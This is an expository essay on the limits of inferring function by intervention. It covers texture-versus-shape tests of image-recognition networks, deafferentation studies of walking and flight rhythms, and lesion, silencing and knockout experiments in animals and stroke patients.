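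The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. Animal textures were patches of skin or fur, while the texture for "bottle" was many bottles together. They kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. Then they merged pairs by *style transfer*, which adjusts an image until its layout matches the object photograph and its local patterns match the texture picture, as measured by a trained network's responses. This gave 1,280 images, five for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

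Ten people saw each image briefly, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape share = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where n_shape and n_texture are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. People scored 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

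The researchers then retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer replaced the texture of every photograph with that of a random painting. The network's shape share rose from 22% to 81%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture and that the bias comes from the training images rather than the architecture. Cue conflict became the standard test of whether a network resembles people in this respect.

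### Problems with the images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that the texture in these images also carried colour and pieces of local shape. Style transfer had spread the texture over the whole picture, including the background, which gave it an advantage because a CNN pools evidence from every part of an image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

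The icons can't explain the networks' answers, since the networks never saw them. A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives some support to the complaint about the background. When they cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white, the networks leaned less towards texture, though the researchers found these images harder to interpret.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. People in the original experiment may therefore have named the shape partly because they couldn't identify the texture.

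The score can also mislead for networks, because it counts only answers that match the shape or the texture. When CNNs could choose from all the ImageNet categories, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, so the score left out about three-quarters of their answers. A network that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time has the same shape share, 80%, as one that names the shape 80% of the time and the texture 20% of the time.

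### Preference and reliance

Even with flawless images, a conflict test shows only which cue outweighs the other. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each category and picks the highest total. A matching shape adds 2.0 and a matching texture adds 2.1, so "cat" scores 4.1 on an ordinary photograph of a cat. An image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture scores 2.0 for "cat" and 2.1 for "elephant". The network picks "elephant" and follows texture in every other conflict like this one, so its shape share is zero.

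A network's *preference* is the cue that decides its answer when two cues disagree, and its *reliance* on a cue is how much its recognition suffers when that cue is missing. This network always prefers texture but doesn't rely on it. When the texture is removed from the cat photograph, "cat" still scores 2.0, and the network still gives the right answer if no other category scores more than 1.0.

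Reliance also depends on how strong the competition is:

| Highest score of any wrong category | Both cues (4.1) | Texture removed (2.0) | Shape removed (2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | right | right | right |
| 2.05 | right | wrong | right |
| 3.0 | right | wrong | wrong |

Each cue contributes the same evidence in every row. Recognition depends entirely on texture when the rival is at 2.05, although texture is only 5% stronger than shape, but recognition requires both cues when the rival is at 3.0.

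Kim and colleagues found something similar in a real network. They made images that contained only shape (white contours on black) or only texture (rearranged patches from inside an object). Each image scored 1/r, where r was the correct category's position in the network's ranking of all its categories, and they averaged these scores. ResNet-50 scored almost equally on shape (0.563) and texture (0.568), yet it favored texture in 78% of conflicts between the two on the older images. The comparison is rough, because the shape images came from ten categories with distinctive outlines and the texture images from ten others with distinctive surfaces.

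A network's preference for shape can increase while its ability to recognise shape falls. Another ResNet-50, trained to withstand small deliberate changes to pixels, chose shape in 74% of conflicts. But on the single-cue images it scored 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture, both lower than the ordinary network's scores. Anyone who saw only its conflict score would have thought it had become better at recognising shapes.

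### Removing one cue at a time

To measure reliance on each cue, Burgert and colleagues degraded one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. They disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but largely spares strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph and chose from a list of names instead of icons.

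The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a network trained on pictures paired with text. The version here is a vision transformer, which compares patches across the whole image instead of sliding filters over it.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
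| ResNet50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The two ResNet50 rows support the claim about training because they share the same architecture. The training images matter too. Networks trained on satellite images depended much more on texture, and several trained on medical images depended heavily on colour.

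The paper's title is stronger than its table supports, though. Reducing texture lowered the standard ResNet50's accuracy by about 20%, slightly more than disrupting global shape did, but lowered people's accuracy by only 2%. The older network did depend on texture more than people do, which is part of what Geirhos and colleagues had argued.

Shuffling disrupts shape, but it also leaves straight seams where unrelated pieces meet. To test the effect of these seams, Burgert and colleagues copied them from an 8-by-8 shuffle onto intact photographs. The standard ResNet50 scored 0.54 with the seams alone and 0.07 with the full shuffle, so the seams could account for roughly half of the damage, although they also interrupt some real contours. ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, scored 0.91 and 0.35, so its losses came mostly from the rearrangement. The assumption that shuffling disrupts only shape therefore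 fails badly for ResNet50 but only slightly for ConvNeXtV2.

The manipulations also differ in strength. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Suppose the evidence in the made-up network shrinks in the same proportions, and the strongest wrong category scores 2.6. The right category then wins with texture reduced, scoring 2.0 + 1.09 = 3.09, but loses with shape reduced, scoring 2.1 + 0.36 = 2.46. The experimenter would report that the network relies on shape, even though texture contributes slightly more.

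### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They argue that a drop in accuracy reflects both how much a network relies on a cue and how much category information the manipulation destroys. Measures of edges and fine detail can't separate the two. For example, shifting a picture of a cat five pixels sideways sharply lowers its shape scores, even though the cat is still just as recognizable.

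Their alternative measures how well the categories remain separated. They describe every image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and use the intact images to find the combinations of features that best distinguish the 16 categories. They then compute J, the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them, for the intact and the altered images. The damage is

1 − J_altered / J_intact,

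which is zero if the categories are as distinct as before. Jiang and colleagues compared blurring, which reduces texture, with a warping of the image that disrupts shape. At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under blurring. They concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

Matching the damage may not have produced the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the manipulations. In a preliminary test with one setting of each manipulation and no matching, blurring already hurt four of the five CNNs more than warping did. ResNet50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blurring and 72% under warping. Blurring also weakens contours, and it reduced one of the study's measures of shape to 0.57 of its original value. The damage index tracks the information in a set of hand-designed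 features, which may not be the information the networks use. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the manipulations, networks, photographs and features they chose.

Kim and colleagues tested suppression in another way. They collected versions of ResNet-50 whose training should have made shape more important, including some trained on images with swapped textures. Burgert and colleagues' benchmark did not show the expected shift towards shape in these networks, while Kim and colleagues' own benchmark did. But this comparison is valid only if the training worked as intended, which is one of the things a benchmark should be used to check. A network trained on images with swapped textures may have learned only to ignore odd textures.

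The evidence still supports a modest version of the 2018 claim. Several older CNNs classify stylised images by texture when it conflicts with shape, and the performance of at least one of them drops more than people's does when texture is weakened. Whether such networks rely more on texture than on shape depends on how the experimenter degrades each, and nobody has yet found a neutral way to degrade both.

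### From answers to internal parts

In all these classification tests, the experimenter sees only the network's answers, and very different internal arrangements can produce the same ones. One network might have a unit that computes s, the evidence from shape, and another that computes t, the evidence from texture. A second network might have units that compute (s + 3t)/4 and (3s + t)/4. In both cases the two units add up to s + t, so the networks give the same answer to every possible image, even though only the first has separately modifiable modules for shape and texture. Tests of language models that use pairs of sentences differing in one word have the same limitation.

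For the same reason, a network that labels an image "elephant" may still have encoded the cat. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Hermann and colleagues and by Islam and colleagues suggesting that a network's intermediate layers can encode shape even when shape doesn't determine the label. They also used the networks' internal features to predict brain activity in eight people who had viewed photographs. Blurring or warping the images worsened the predictions less for vision transformers than for CNNs. This method compares whole sets of features and doesn't identify what any one unit does.

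Controlled images reveal more when researchers also change the network's structure. BagNets, for example, are variants of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of an image. Geirhos and colleagues found that a BagNet limited to 9-pixel-wide patches reached 70% top-five accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10% on versions with painted textures, even after training on them. The full ResNet-50 still reached 79% on the painted versions. On Kim and colleagues' single-cue images, BagNets limited to patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide scored 0.05, 0.10 and 0.24 for shape, compared with 0.56 for ResNet-50, while all three scored above 0.7 for texture. Recognising shape evidently requires a wide view of the image, but these scores are consistent with either a separate shape module or units that mix shape with texture.

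## Cutting off sensory input to isolate a neural circuit

An experimenter can stop sensory signals from reaching an animal's nervous system instead of simplifying what the animal senses. *Deafferentation* means cutting the nerve fibres that carry sensory signals inwards while sparing those that carry commands to the muscles. Mammalian anatomy makes this easier because sensory fibres enter the spinal cord through roots at the back and motor fibres leave through roots at the front. A more drastic method is to remove a piece of the nervous system, keep it alive in a dish and record from the cut ends of its nerves.

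Physiologists cut sensory nerves to find out how animals keep up a rhythm such as walking or flight. The rhythm might be a chain of reflexes, in which each movement excites *proprioceptors*, the sense organs that respond to the body's own position and motion, and their signals trigger the next movement. Or circuits in the central nervous system might generate the rhythm. Cutting the sensory nerves should stop a chain of reflexes but need not stop a centrally generated rhythm. Charles Sherrington, who won a Nobel Prize in 1932 for his work on reflexes, favoured the reflex explanation. According to *The Central Nervous Control of Insect Flight*, an essay on the history of the question, the reflex explanation remained predominant until 1961.

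### Brown's cats

The evidence against it had come from Sherrington's own laboratory fifty years earlier. Calabrese and Marder (2026), in *Blue plaque review series*, describe how Thomas Graham Brown removed sensation from the muscles of a cat's hind legs by cutting their sensory roots. He disabled every muscle except a flexor and an extensor at one ankle, and tied their tendons to levers that traced each contraction on a turning drum. Then he cut through the spinal cord just in front of the part that serves the hind legs. The cut separated that part of the cord from the brain and set off a burst of activity.

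The ankle first stayed mostly flexed. The two muscles then alternated as they do in stepping, and finally extension predominated. Brown wrote that this stepping "scarcely differs, if indeed it differs at all" from stepping with the sensory roots intact. He concluded in 1911 that the spinal cord generates the rhythm and that proprioceptors regulate it, mainly by fitting each step to the ground.

Brown also proposed a mechanism in which one group of neurons, or *half-centre*, drives flexion, another drives extension, and each inhibits the other. Mutual inhibition alone would let whichever group fired first keep the other silent, so he added that the active group might tire or the silent one might rebound. Physiologists have since built a half-centre pair from two crab neurons that were silent on their own. A computer calculated the currents that mutual inhibition would produce and injected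 them into the cells, together with a current that helps an inhibited cell recover, and the neurons began to fire in alternation. The mechanism therefore works, but it is harder to say whether a cat's spinal cord uses it. Calabrese and Marder describe the search for the half-centres behind stepping as unfinished.

Experimenters also have to check that a rhythm recorded from a deafferented animal comes from the animal and not from the stimulus. Sherrington had made deafferented muscles "step" by stimulating two nerves electrically. Egger and Wyman (1969), in *A reappraisal of reflex stepping in the cat*, measured how the response depended on the interval between pulses to the two nerves, and their work suggests that Sherrington's rhythm may have come from his two stimulators. Two devices giving 20 and 21 pulses a second, for example, drift in and out of phase once a second. Brown's stimulus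 was a single cut, so it could not have supplied a rhythm.

### Wilson's locusts

Brown's contemporaries largely ignored him. The field changed with Donald Wilson's experiments on locusts. Wilson later told Calabrese that he began them hoping to show that proprioceptors in the wings were critical to the flight rhythm. A locust beats its wings about 17 times a second, using elevator muscles to raise them and depressor muscles to lower them. In *The Central Nervous Control of Flight in a Locust* (1961), Wilson first recorded from the wings' sensory nerves and found that they fired at particular points in each beat, so they carried enough information to run a chain of reflexes. He then removed these signals in stages, usually blowing air at hairs on the head to keep the animal flying.

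| Preparation | Animals | Cycles per second |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | – | about 17 |
| Tegulae (sense organs at the wing bases) burnt | 3 | 16–18 at first |
| Front sensory branch of each wing nerve cut | 7 | 15–17 at first, falling to 13–15 |
| Each of these nerves cut completely | 5 | 8, 9 and 11; roughly half normal in two |
| Head and half of the thorax | 11 | 4–12, most often about 7 |
| Head and nerve cord, no thoracic muscles | 3 | 4–10 |

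The flight rhythm slowed but continued. Where Wilson could still record from the muscles, elevators and depressors alternated roughly as they do in flight. In the last preparation, no wings or flight muscles remained, so nothing could send back signals timed to a wingbeat.

The wind was steady, and Wilson also tested whether electrical stimulation could produce the rhythm. Twice a second, he gave the nerve cord a burst of rapid shocks lasting a tenth of a second. Between bursts, the muscles went through four or five cycles at about 10 a second, much faster than the rate of the bursts. Wilson and Robert Wyman later obtained the flight rhythm from headless locusts by stimulating the cord at random intervals.

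It is less certain that the wingbeat slowed only because sensory input was lost. The nerve that Wilson cut completely also contains the motor fibres of one set of depressor muscles, so the cut stopped commands to those muscles as well as removing sensation. In another locust, those motor fibres fell silent during flight and the wingbeat stayed at normal speed, which partly answers this objection. The surgery itself may also have contributed to the slowing. In one locust divided lengthwise, the rhythm had already dropped to about 7 cycles a second before he cut the remaining sensory nerves, and it dropped only to about 6 afterwards.

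Wilson's locust experiments refuted the claim that the flight rhythm needs feedback timed to the wingbeat. Researchers now call a network that can produce such a rhythm without rhythmic input a *central pattern generator*, and they have found one for nearly every rhythmic movement they have studied. Wilson suspected that the flight rhythm came from many small pacemakers, possibly the motor neurons themselves, that normally lock together, rather than from a single module. He saw no support for a separate "flight control centre". When he cut the connections between the ganglia (clusters of neurons) that serve the front and hind wings, he could excite a rhythm in either one independently. In badly deteriorated preparations, individual muscles fired at unrelated rates.

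He also cautioned that reflexes might be able to produce the same pattern, even though a central circuit exists. Burrows later similarly noted that in locusts, feedback loops could still act alongside the central circuit.

### A slower copy or a different pattern

Wilson thought sensory input raised the frequency of the central pattern and made small adjustments to it. If so, a deafferented locust would show the normal mechanism running slowly. Pearson and Wolf (1987), in *Comparison of motor patterns in the intact and deafferented flight system*, tested this in another locust species. They held the animals upside down in front of a wind tunnel and recorded from elevator and depressor muscles, with the wing nerves intact or cut.

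| Measurement | Intact | Deafferented |
|---|---|---|
| Wingbeat frequency | normal | about half |
| Start of depressor activity to start of elevator activity | about 20 ms | 50–90 ms |
| End of elevator activity to start of depressor activity | – | little changed |
| Elevator spikes per cycle | 1–2 | 1–5 |
| Which elevators start first | front and hind almost together | front |

Cutting the nerves made one interval considerably more than twice as long and left another almost unchanged, whereas slowing the whole pattern to half speed would have doubled both. Wilson had noticed that most of the slowing occurred between depressor and elevator activity, but he still regarded the overall pattern as much the same. Pearson and Wolf called the two patterns qualitatively different. They found one feature that survived in most animals, the hindwing depressors' lead of 5 to 10 milliseconds over the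 forewing depressors, and attributed it mainly to central circuits.

*A reconsideration of the central pattern generator concept for locust flight* replied to such doubts by reporting a treatment that increased the frequency and duration of deafferented flight activity to values comparable with those of intact tethered locusts. The central circuit can evidently run faster than it did in Wilson's preparations. But Pearson and Wolf's objection concerned the timing within each beat, and a normal frequency doesn't by itself mean the elevators start at the normal moment.

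The locusts show that even if an isolated part can produce a pattern, the intact animal may produce it in another way. This applies to the chemicals that start a rhythm as well as to the circuits that maintain it. Octopamine, a substance that insect neurons release, can activate the flight generator in an isolated locust nervous system, so it was a natural candidate for the signal that starts flight. Buhl, Schildberger and Stevenson (2008), in *A muscarinic cholinergic mechanism underlies activation of the central pattern generator*, found that several related substances could also activate it, as could drugs that mimic acetylcholine, another chemical messenger. They concluded that flight depends on an acetylcholine mechanism.

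### When the isolated part falls silent

A lost or disturbed rhythm is weaker evidence than a surviving one, since the experimenter may have damaged the circuit. In 1960 Hughes and Wiersma recorded from the nerve cord of a crayfish, which beats the small limbs under its abdomen in sequence. The rhythm stayed essentially normal as long as one nerve root remained intact. When they cut that root too, the cord still fired in intermittent bursts, but the pattern, frequency and timing of the bursts were abnormal, so Hughes and Wiersma concluded that proprioceptive signals were important for coordinating the limbs. Ikeda and Wiersma later showed that isolated cords, if properly maintained, could produce the complete, coordinated rhythm spontaneously. Wilson also had to maintain his locusts, whose responses lasted only if he pumped moist air through their breathing tubes.

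Even a healthy preparation can change after it loses its inputs. The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons on the stomach of crabs and lobsters, contains two fairly independent pattern generators. One controls the teeth that grind food, and the other controls the pylorus, the region behind them. Neurons elsewhere send the ganglion chemical signals that excite both. When physiologists cut the nerve carrying these signals, the pyloric rhythm can soon stop. If they keep the ganglion alive in a dish, the rhythm can return after some days without those inputs.

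An experimenter who recorded on the first day would find that the ganglion needs outside input to produce its rhythm, while a recording a week later would lead to the opposite finding. Both findings would be correct when they were made, but the ganglion changes between the two recordings because its neurons adjust to the loss of input, as brain tissue can after a lesion. The later rhythm therefore doesn't show what the ganglion could have done alone before it adjusted.

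The same difficulty affects tests of Brown's half-centres. Researchers have surgically separated the left and right sides of the spinal cord in tadpoles, lampreys, salamanders, turtles, mice and rats, and each side could still produce rhythmic bursts. This seemed to show that inhibition between the sides coordinates the rhythm but isn't needed to generate it. *Fast Silencing Reveals a Lost Role for Reciprocal Inhibition in Locomotion* instead used rapid, reversible silencing, which gives the remaining neurons less time to adjust, and found a role for this inhibition that the surgical experiments had missed.

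### Putting the feedback back

A small made-up model shows why comparing intact and deafferented animals isn't enough to work out what feedback does. Let the elevators start when a signal from the wings arrives, s milliseconds after the depressors, or when a central timer runs out after c milliseconds, whichever comes first. The depressors fire again 30 milliseconds later, so one cycle lasts

T = min(s, c) + 30.

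With s = 20 and c = 70, the intact cycle lasts 50 milliseconds, or 20 beats a second. Cutting the sensory nerves leaves only the timer, and the cycle lengthens to 100 milliseconds. The timer can sustain a rhythm alone, but it never sets the pace of normal flight because the wing signal always arrives first.

Now suppose that the wing signals excite the central circuit in a general way rather than triggering anything. Its timer then runs out after 20 milliseconds instead of 70, no matter when in the cycle the signals arrive. This animal also has a cycle of 50 milliseconds when intact and 100 when deafferented. To tell the two mechanisms apart, an experimenter can cut the sensory nerves and stimulate their stumps once per cycle at a chosen delay after the depressors fire.

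| How feedback works | Intact | Nerves cut | Pulse at 20 ms | Pulse at 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers the elevators | 50 ms | 100 ms | 50 ms | 70 ms |
| Excites the circuit generally | 50 ms | 100 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |

Wilson tried to control the wingbeat rhythm in five locusts by stimulating the stumps of their wing nerves. He could change the frequency slightly but couldn't control the timing. In *A Stretch Reflex Controlling Wingbeat Frequency* (1963), Wilson and Gettrup described how sensory input from the wings affects the rhythm by reflex. Their work showed that a locust needs this input to reach its normal wingbeat frequency, but that the input need not be timed to the wingbeat. This supports the idea that the input acts as general excitation.

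Later experiments suggested that feedback triggers the firing of the elevators. Pearson and Wolf cite several studies from the 1980s in which wing proprioceptors had strong effects tied to the phase of the wingbeat, including work on the stretch receptors, which respond as the wing rises. Wilson stimulated a whole nerve, which excites a mixture of fibres and may have hidden the effect of any one kind. It is also possible that some feedback signals raise the general level of excitation while others set when the elevators fire.

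Restoring feedback tests the sensory side of the system, but researchers also have to test the central side with the senses intact. In the model with triggering, for example, shortening the timer from 70 to 60 milliseconds speeds up the deafferented animal but has no effect on the intact one. Pearson and Wolf recorded from inside the motor neurons of both intact and deafferented locusts and traced the altered pattern to major changes in the signals reaching the elevator neurons. Whatever drives those neurons after deafferentation is therefore probably only part of what drives them in normal flight.

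## Removing parts of living systems: lesions, silencing and gene knockouts

Cutting a sensory nerve removes one of a circuit's inputs. Biologists also remove parts of the system itself by destroying a brain area, silencing it with a drug or disabling a gene. If the animal can no longer do something, they infer that the missing part used to do it. The psychologist Richard Gregory, in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, used a radio to explain why this inference is unsafe. If someone takes a part out of a radio, the set might howl, but that doesn't mean the part's function was to suppress howling. Removing the part creates a different system, in which each remaining part works differently.

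A radio can howl when its circuits pick up sound from its own loudspeaker and amplify it again. Suppose each trip round this loop multiplies a stray signal by 0.6, so that less than 1% of it is left after ten trips. Suppose also that this figure includes the effect of a second loudspeaker in another room, which happens to halve the signal on each trip. If somebody disconnects the second loudspeaker, each trip multiplies the signal by 1.2, and after ten trips it is about six times as large and still growing. The second loudspeaker did prevent the howl, but its job was to play music in the other room. Some radios do contain a component whose job is to prevent howling, and removing it would produce the same noise, so the noise alone doesn't show what the removed part was for.

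In *The brain as an engineering problem* (1961), Gregory argued that interpreting the effect of removing a part requires some idea of how the whole machine works. He thought such systems could still be analysed, and complained that the Gestalt psychologists' appeals to "organic unities" tended to discourage further enquiry.

An experimenter who concludes that a part performs a function because the function fails without it has to assume isolation and constancy, and also that the part contributed something specific to the function. A radio's power supply, for example, is essential to the music but has no influence on the tune. Concluding that a part has no role in a function because the function survives its removal requires assuming that nothing else took over.

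Better technique can help confine a lesion to its target. *A robust role for motor cortex* reports that early experimenters cut, sucked or burned tissue away and often destroyed nerve fibres that were only passing through. Toxins such as ibotenic acid kill the cell bodies in an area and largely spare those fibres. Strokes are less selective than these toxins. *Brain disconnections link structural connectivity with function and behaviour* (Thiebaut de Schotten, Foulon and Nachev, 2020) used 1,333 strokes to map how damage also disconnects areas that it leaves intact. But even a perfectly confined lesion can change how the rest of the brain works.

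### Silencing and destroying the same area

Neurologists have long known that damage to one part of the brain can disturb distant areas that received signals from it. Constantin von Monakow named this effect *diaschisis*, which *Characterization of structural and functional network organization after focal prefrontal lesions* defines as a loss of neuronal activity caused by the sudden loss of inputs from the damaged region. A patient may therefore lose functions that the damaged area never performed.

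Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, tested how misleading the effects of silencing a brain area can be. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water, and each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side that controls the favoured paw. This severely disrupted the rats' timing and paw movements. But rats with permanent lesions of motor cortex, tested 5 to 10 days after surgery, had performed normally, although their lesions were far larger than the area the drug reached.

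One rat performed badly under the lowest dose of muscimol but normally ten days after the researchers had destroyed its motor cortex. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the laboratory discovered the discrepancy by chance, after Bence Ölveczky accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug and decided to destroy the area and compare the effects. In five other rats, stimulating motor cortex with light also disrupted the lever presses, although the stimulation lasted as little as 50 milliseconds and was too weak to move a resting animal.

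They looked for the cause in zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. An area called Nif excites another called HVC, which is thought to set the timing of the song. Five birds began singing again two days after losing Nif on both sides, and their songs were much as before. Five others received muscimol in Nif and usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without an HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the change in song was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

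Birds rarely sing in the first day or two after surgery, so the earlier lesion studies could have missed a brief disturbance. Otchy and colleagues therefore implanted electrodes in 11 birds, let them recover, then destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, HVC's spontaneous activity dropped sharply and then recovered, with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. By the second day, the songs were normal again. The pattern of HVC activity during song also returned, mostly overnight, when the birds weren't singing.

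In Otchy and colleagues' computer model, HVC is a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next, with extra input from Nif. When they removed that input, many neurons no longer reached the threshold for firing, and the chain ran slowly or stopped early. When they let each neuron gradually lower its threshold, the chain recovered. Real birds' songs also slowed and broke off early more often after the lesion, then recovered. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms could explain this, and they had no comparable recordings from the rats.

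An area is *instructive* for a behaviour if it contributes essential information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. An area is *permissive* if the behaviour currently depends on its activity but the area supplies no such information or computation. By this definition, Nif is permissive for adult song. Silencing it temporarily made it look instructive because HVC had no time to adjust.

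Recovery doesn't always mean the lost area was merely permissive, though. Monkeys can start rapid eye movements through either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. *Methods matter*, a guide to such techniques, explains that destroying either causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. Each evidently does work that the other can also do. An experimenter who destroyed only the frontal eye field and saw the animal recover could wrongly conclude that it played no part in eye movements.

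A behaviour can also recover before the circuit has fully returned to normal. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently silenced many of the inhibitory neurons in the HVC of adult songbirds. The birds' songs were disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the originals. Even then, individual HVC neurons fired less than normal while the birds rested in the dark.

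### Restoring sight with a second lesion

Removing more tissue sometimes restores the lost function. James Sprague described the best-known example in 1966, in *Interaction of cortex and superior colliculus in mediation of visually guided behavior*. When he removed a large area of cortex, including the visual areas, from the left side of a cat's brain, the cat became blind in the right half of its visual field. Neurologists attributed this kind of blindness to the loss of the cortex and considered it permanent. But when Sprague then removed the right superior colliculus, the cat could again respond to things on its right.

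Sprague concluded that losing the left cortex had depressed the left colliculus, which could otherwise have guided the cat, and that inhibition from the right colliculus kept it depressed. Cutting the fibres between the two colliculi also restored vision, which supports his explanation because the cut left the right colliculus in place.

This could work as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose the left colliculus receives 4 units of excitation from the eyes, 3 units of excitation from the cortex, and 3 units of inhibition from the right colliculus. Its total is 4, and it needs at least 2 to turn the cat's head. Without the cortex, the total falls to 1 and the cat doesn't turn. Without the right colliculus as well, the total returns to 4 and the cat can turn again.

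A part's function isn't simply whatever changes when someone removes it. By that rule, the right colliculus would have the function of making the cat blind. Gregory's howl suppressor is an example of the same mistake. The first lesion is misleading too, because it suggests that the cat needs visual cortex to turn towards a moving object, when it doesn't. The recovery is fairly limited, however. Grantome, a database of research grants, describes it as the return of the orienting response, in which the cat turns its head, eyes, ears and body towards a stimulus. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a cat without visual cortex can recognise what it is looking at.

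### Genes that make up for a missing gene

Geneticists can also remove a part permanently or temporarily. A *knockout* changes the DNA of a gene so that the animal never has a working copy. A *knockdown* leaves the DNA alone and blocks the RNA that cells copy from it. In zebrafish, researchers often do this by injecting embryos with morpholinos, short synthetic strands that bind to the RNA.

In 2015, Rossi and colleagues compared knockdown and knockout of *egfl7*, a gene involved in blood vessel growth. According to *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model*, knockdown caused severe vessel malformations, but knockout embryos had no obvious defects. Rossi and colleagues attributed the difference to the genes for Emilins, proteins that, like Egfl7, belong to the material around cells. These genes had become more active in the knockout fish but not in the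 knockdown fish. Many biologists would have blamed the morpholinos used for knockdown, which can be toxic or block the wrong message. A later study of a muscle gene, *actc1b*, found the same pattern. The knockdowns had severe muscle disease, while the knockouts had only mild muscle defects because a closely related gene had become more active.

To help distinguish compensation from a toxic morpholino, researchers can run a control in which they inject the morpholino into knockout embryos, which have no working copy of the gene for it to block. The morpholino should harm these embryos as much as normal ones if it causes damage by affecting something else, but less if the knockouts have compensated. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* reports this test for another zebrafish gene, in which a deletion of two letters of DNA had left the fish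 healthy. After the injection, the knockouts grew significantly longer vessels between their body segments than normal embryos did, as expected if they had compensated.

The knockout itself seems to trigger the response. According to *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a 2024 review, many mutations introduce an early stop signal into the gene's RNA, and cells destroy the faulty RNA, which increases the activity of related genes. If this is right, the cell is reacting to the faulty RNA rather than to the missing protein, and two knockouts of the same gene could differ because only one produces faulty RNA.

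Compensation doesn't explain every disagreement between knockouts and knockdowns. *Systematic genome editing of the genes on zebrafish Chromosome 1 by CRISPR/Cas9* notes that a large proportion of knockouts fail to reproduce published effects of knockdown. Some of those effects probably came from morpholinos that were toxic or hit the wrong target. The 2024 review adds that compensation can appear in older fish and be absent in younger ones. In *Genetic compensation* (2017), El-Brolosy and Stainier trace reports of compensation for a knocked-out gene back to work on yeast in 1969, but say that its molecular mechanisms are still poorly understood.

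In both the finches and the fish, the temporary intervention caused a severe defect and the permanent one caused little or none. Otchy and colleagues trusted the permanent lesion and concluded that Nif isn't needed for adult song, whereas the fish geneticists concluded that the knockout had hidden a real role for *egfl7*. Both conclusions are reasonable, but only because each group also measured something inside the animal. In the finches, HVC appears to have returned to producing its own pattern, while the fish made more of other proteins that could stand in for the missing one. In other cases, it can be harder to tell whether an area has adjusted or a substitute has taken over.

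### Strokes follow blood vessels

Researchers who study people usually can't choose what to remove. They collect brain scans from patients with strokes, divide the images into small cubes called *voxels*, and test whether damage at each voxel is associated with a particular deficit. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, a 2023 guide, calls this the most popular technique. The technique treats damage at each voxel as independent of damage elsewhere. But a stroke kills tissue that the blocked artery supplied, so neighbouring areas on the same artery tend to die together.

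Suppose an ability depends on region A, and damage to either the front or the back half of A destroys the ability. Region B has nothing to do with the ability but is supplied by the same artery. Of 100 patients, 20 lose the front half of A and B, 20 lose the back half of A and B, and 60 have strokes elsewhere.

| Place | Patients with the deficit who have damage here | Patients without the deficit who have damage here |
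|---|---|---|
| Front half of A | 20 of 40 | 0 of 60 |
| Back half of A | 20 of 40 | 0 of 60 |
| B | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 |

Damage to the irrelevant region predicts the deficit perfectly, so that region looks more important than the critical one. Repeating the study with 1,000 similar patients would make researchers more confident in this wrong conclusion.

Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, used scans from 581 stroke patients to measure how far standard lesion analysis misplaces a function. The true location of most functions is unknown, so they simulated deficits with known locations. For each of 90,469 voxels, they labelled every patient with damage there as having a deficit, ran the standard analysis, and measured the distance from that voxel to the centre of the resulting cluster. The average error was 15.7 millimetres, enough to move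 a function into a different lobe, and the errors followed the branches of the arteries.

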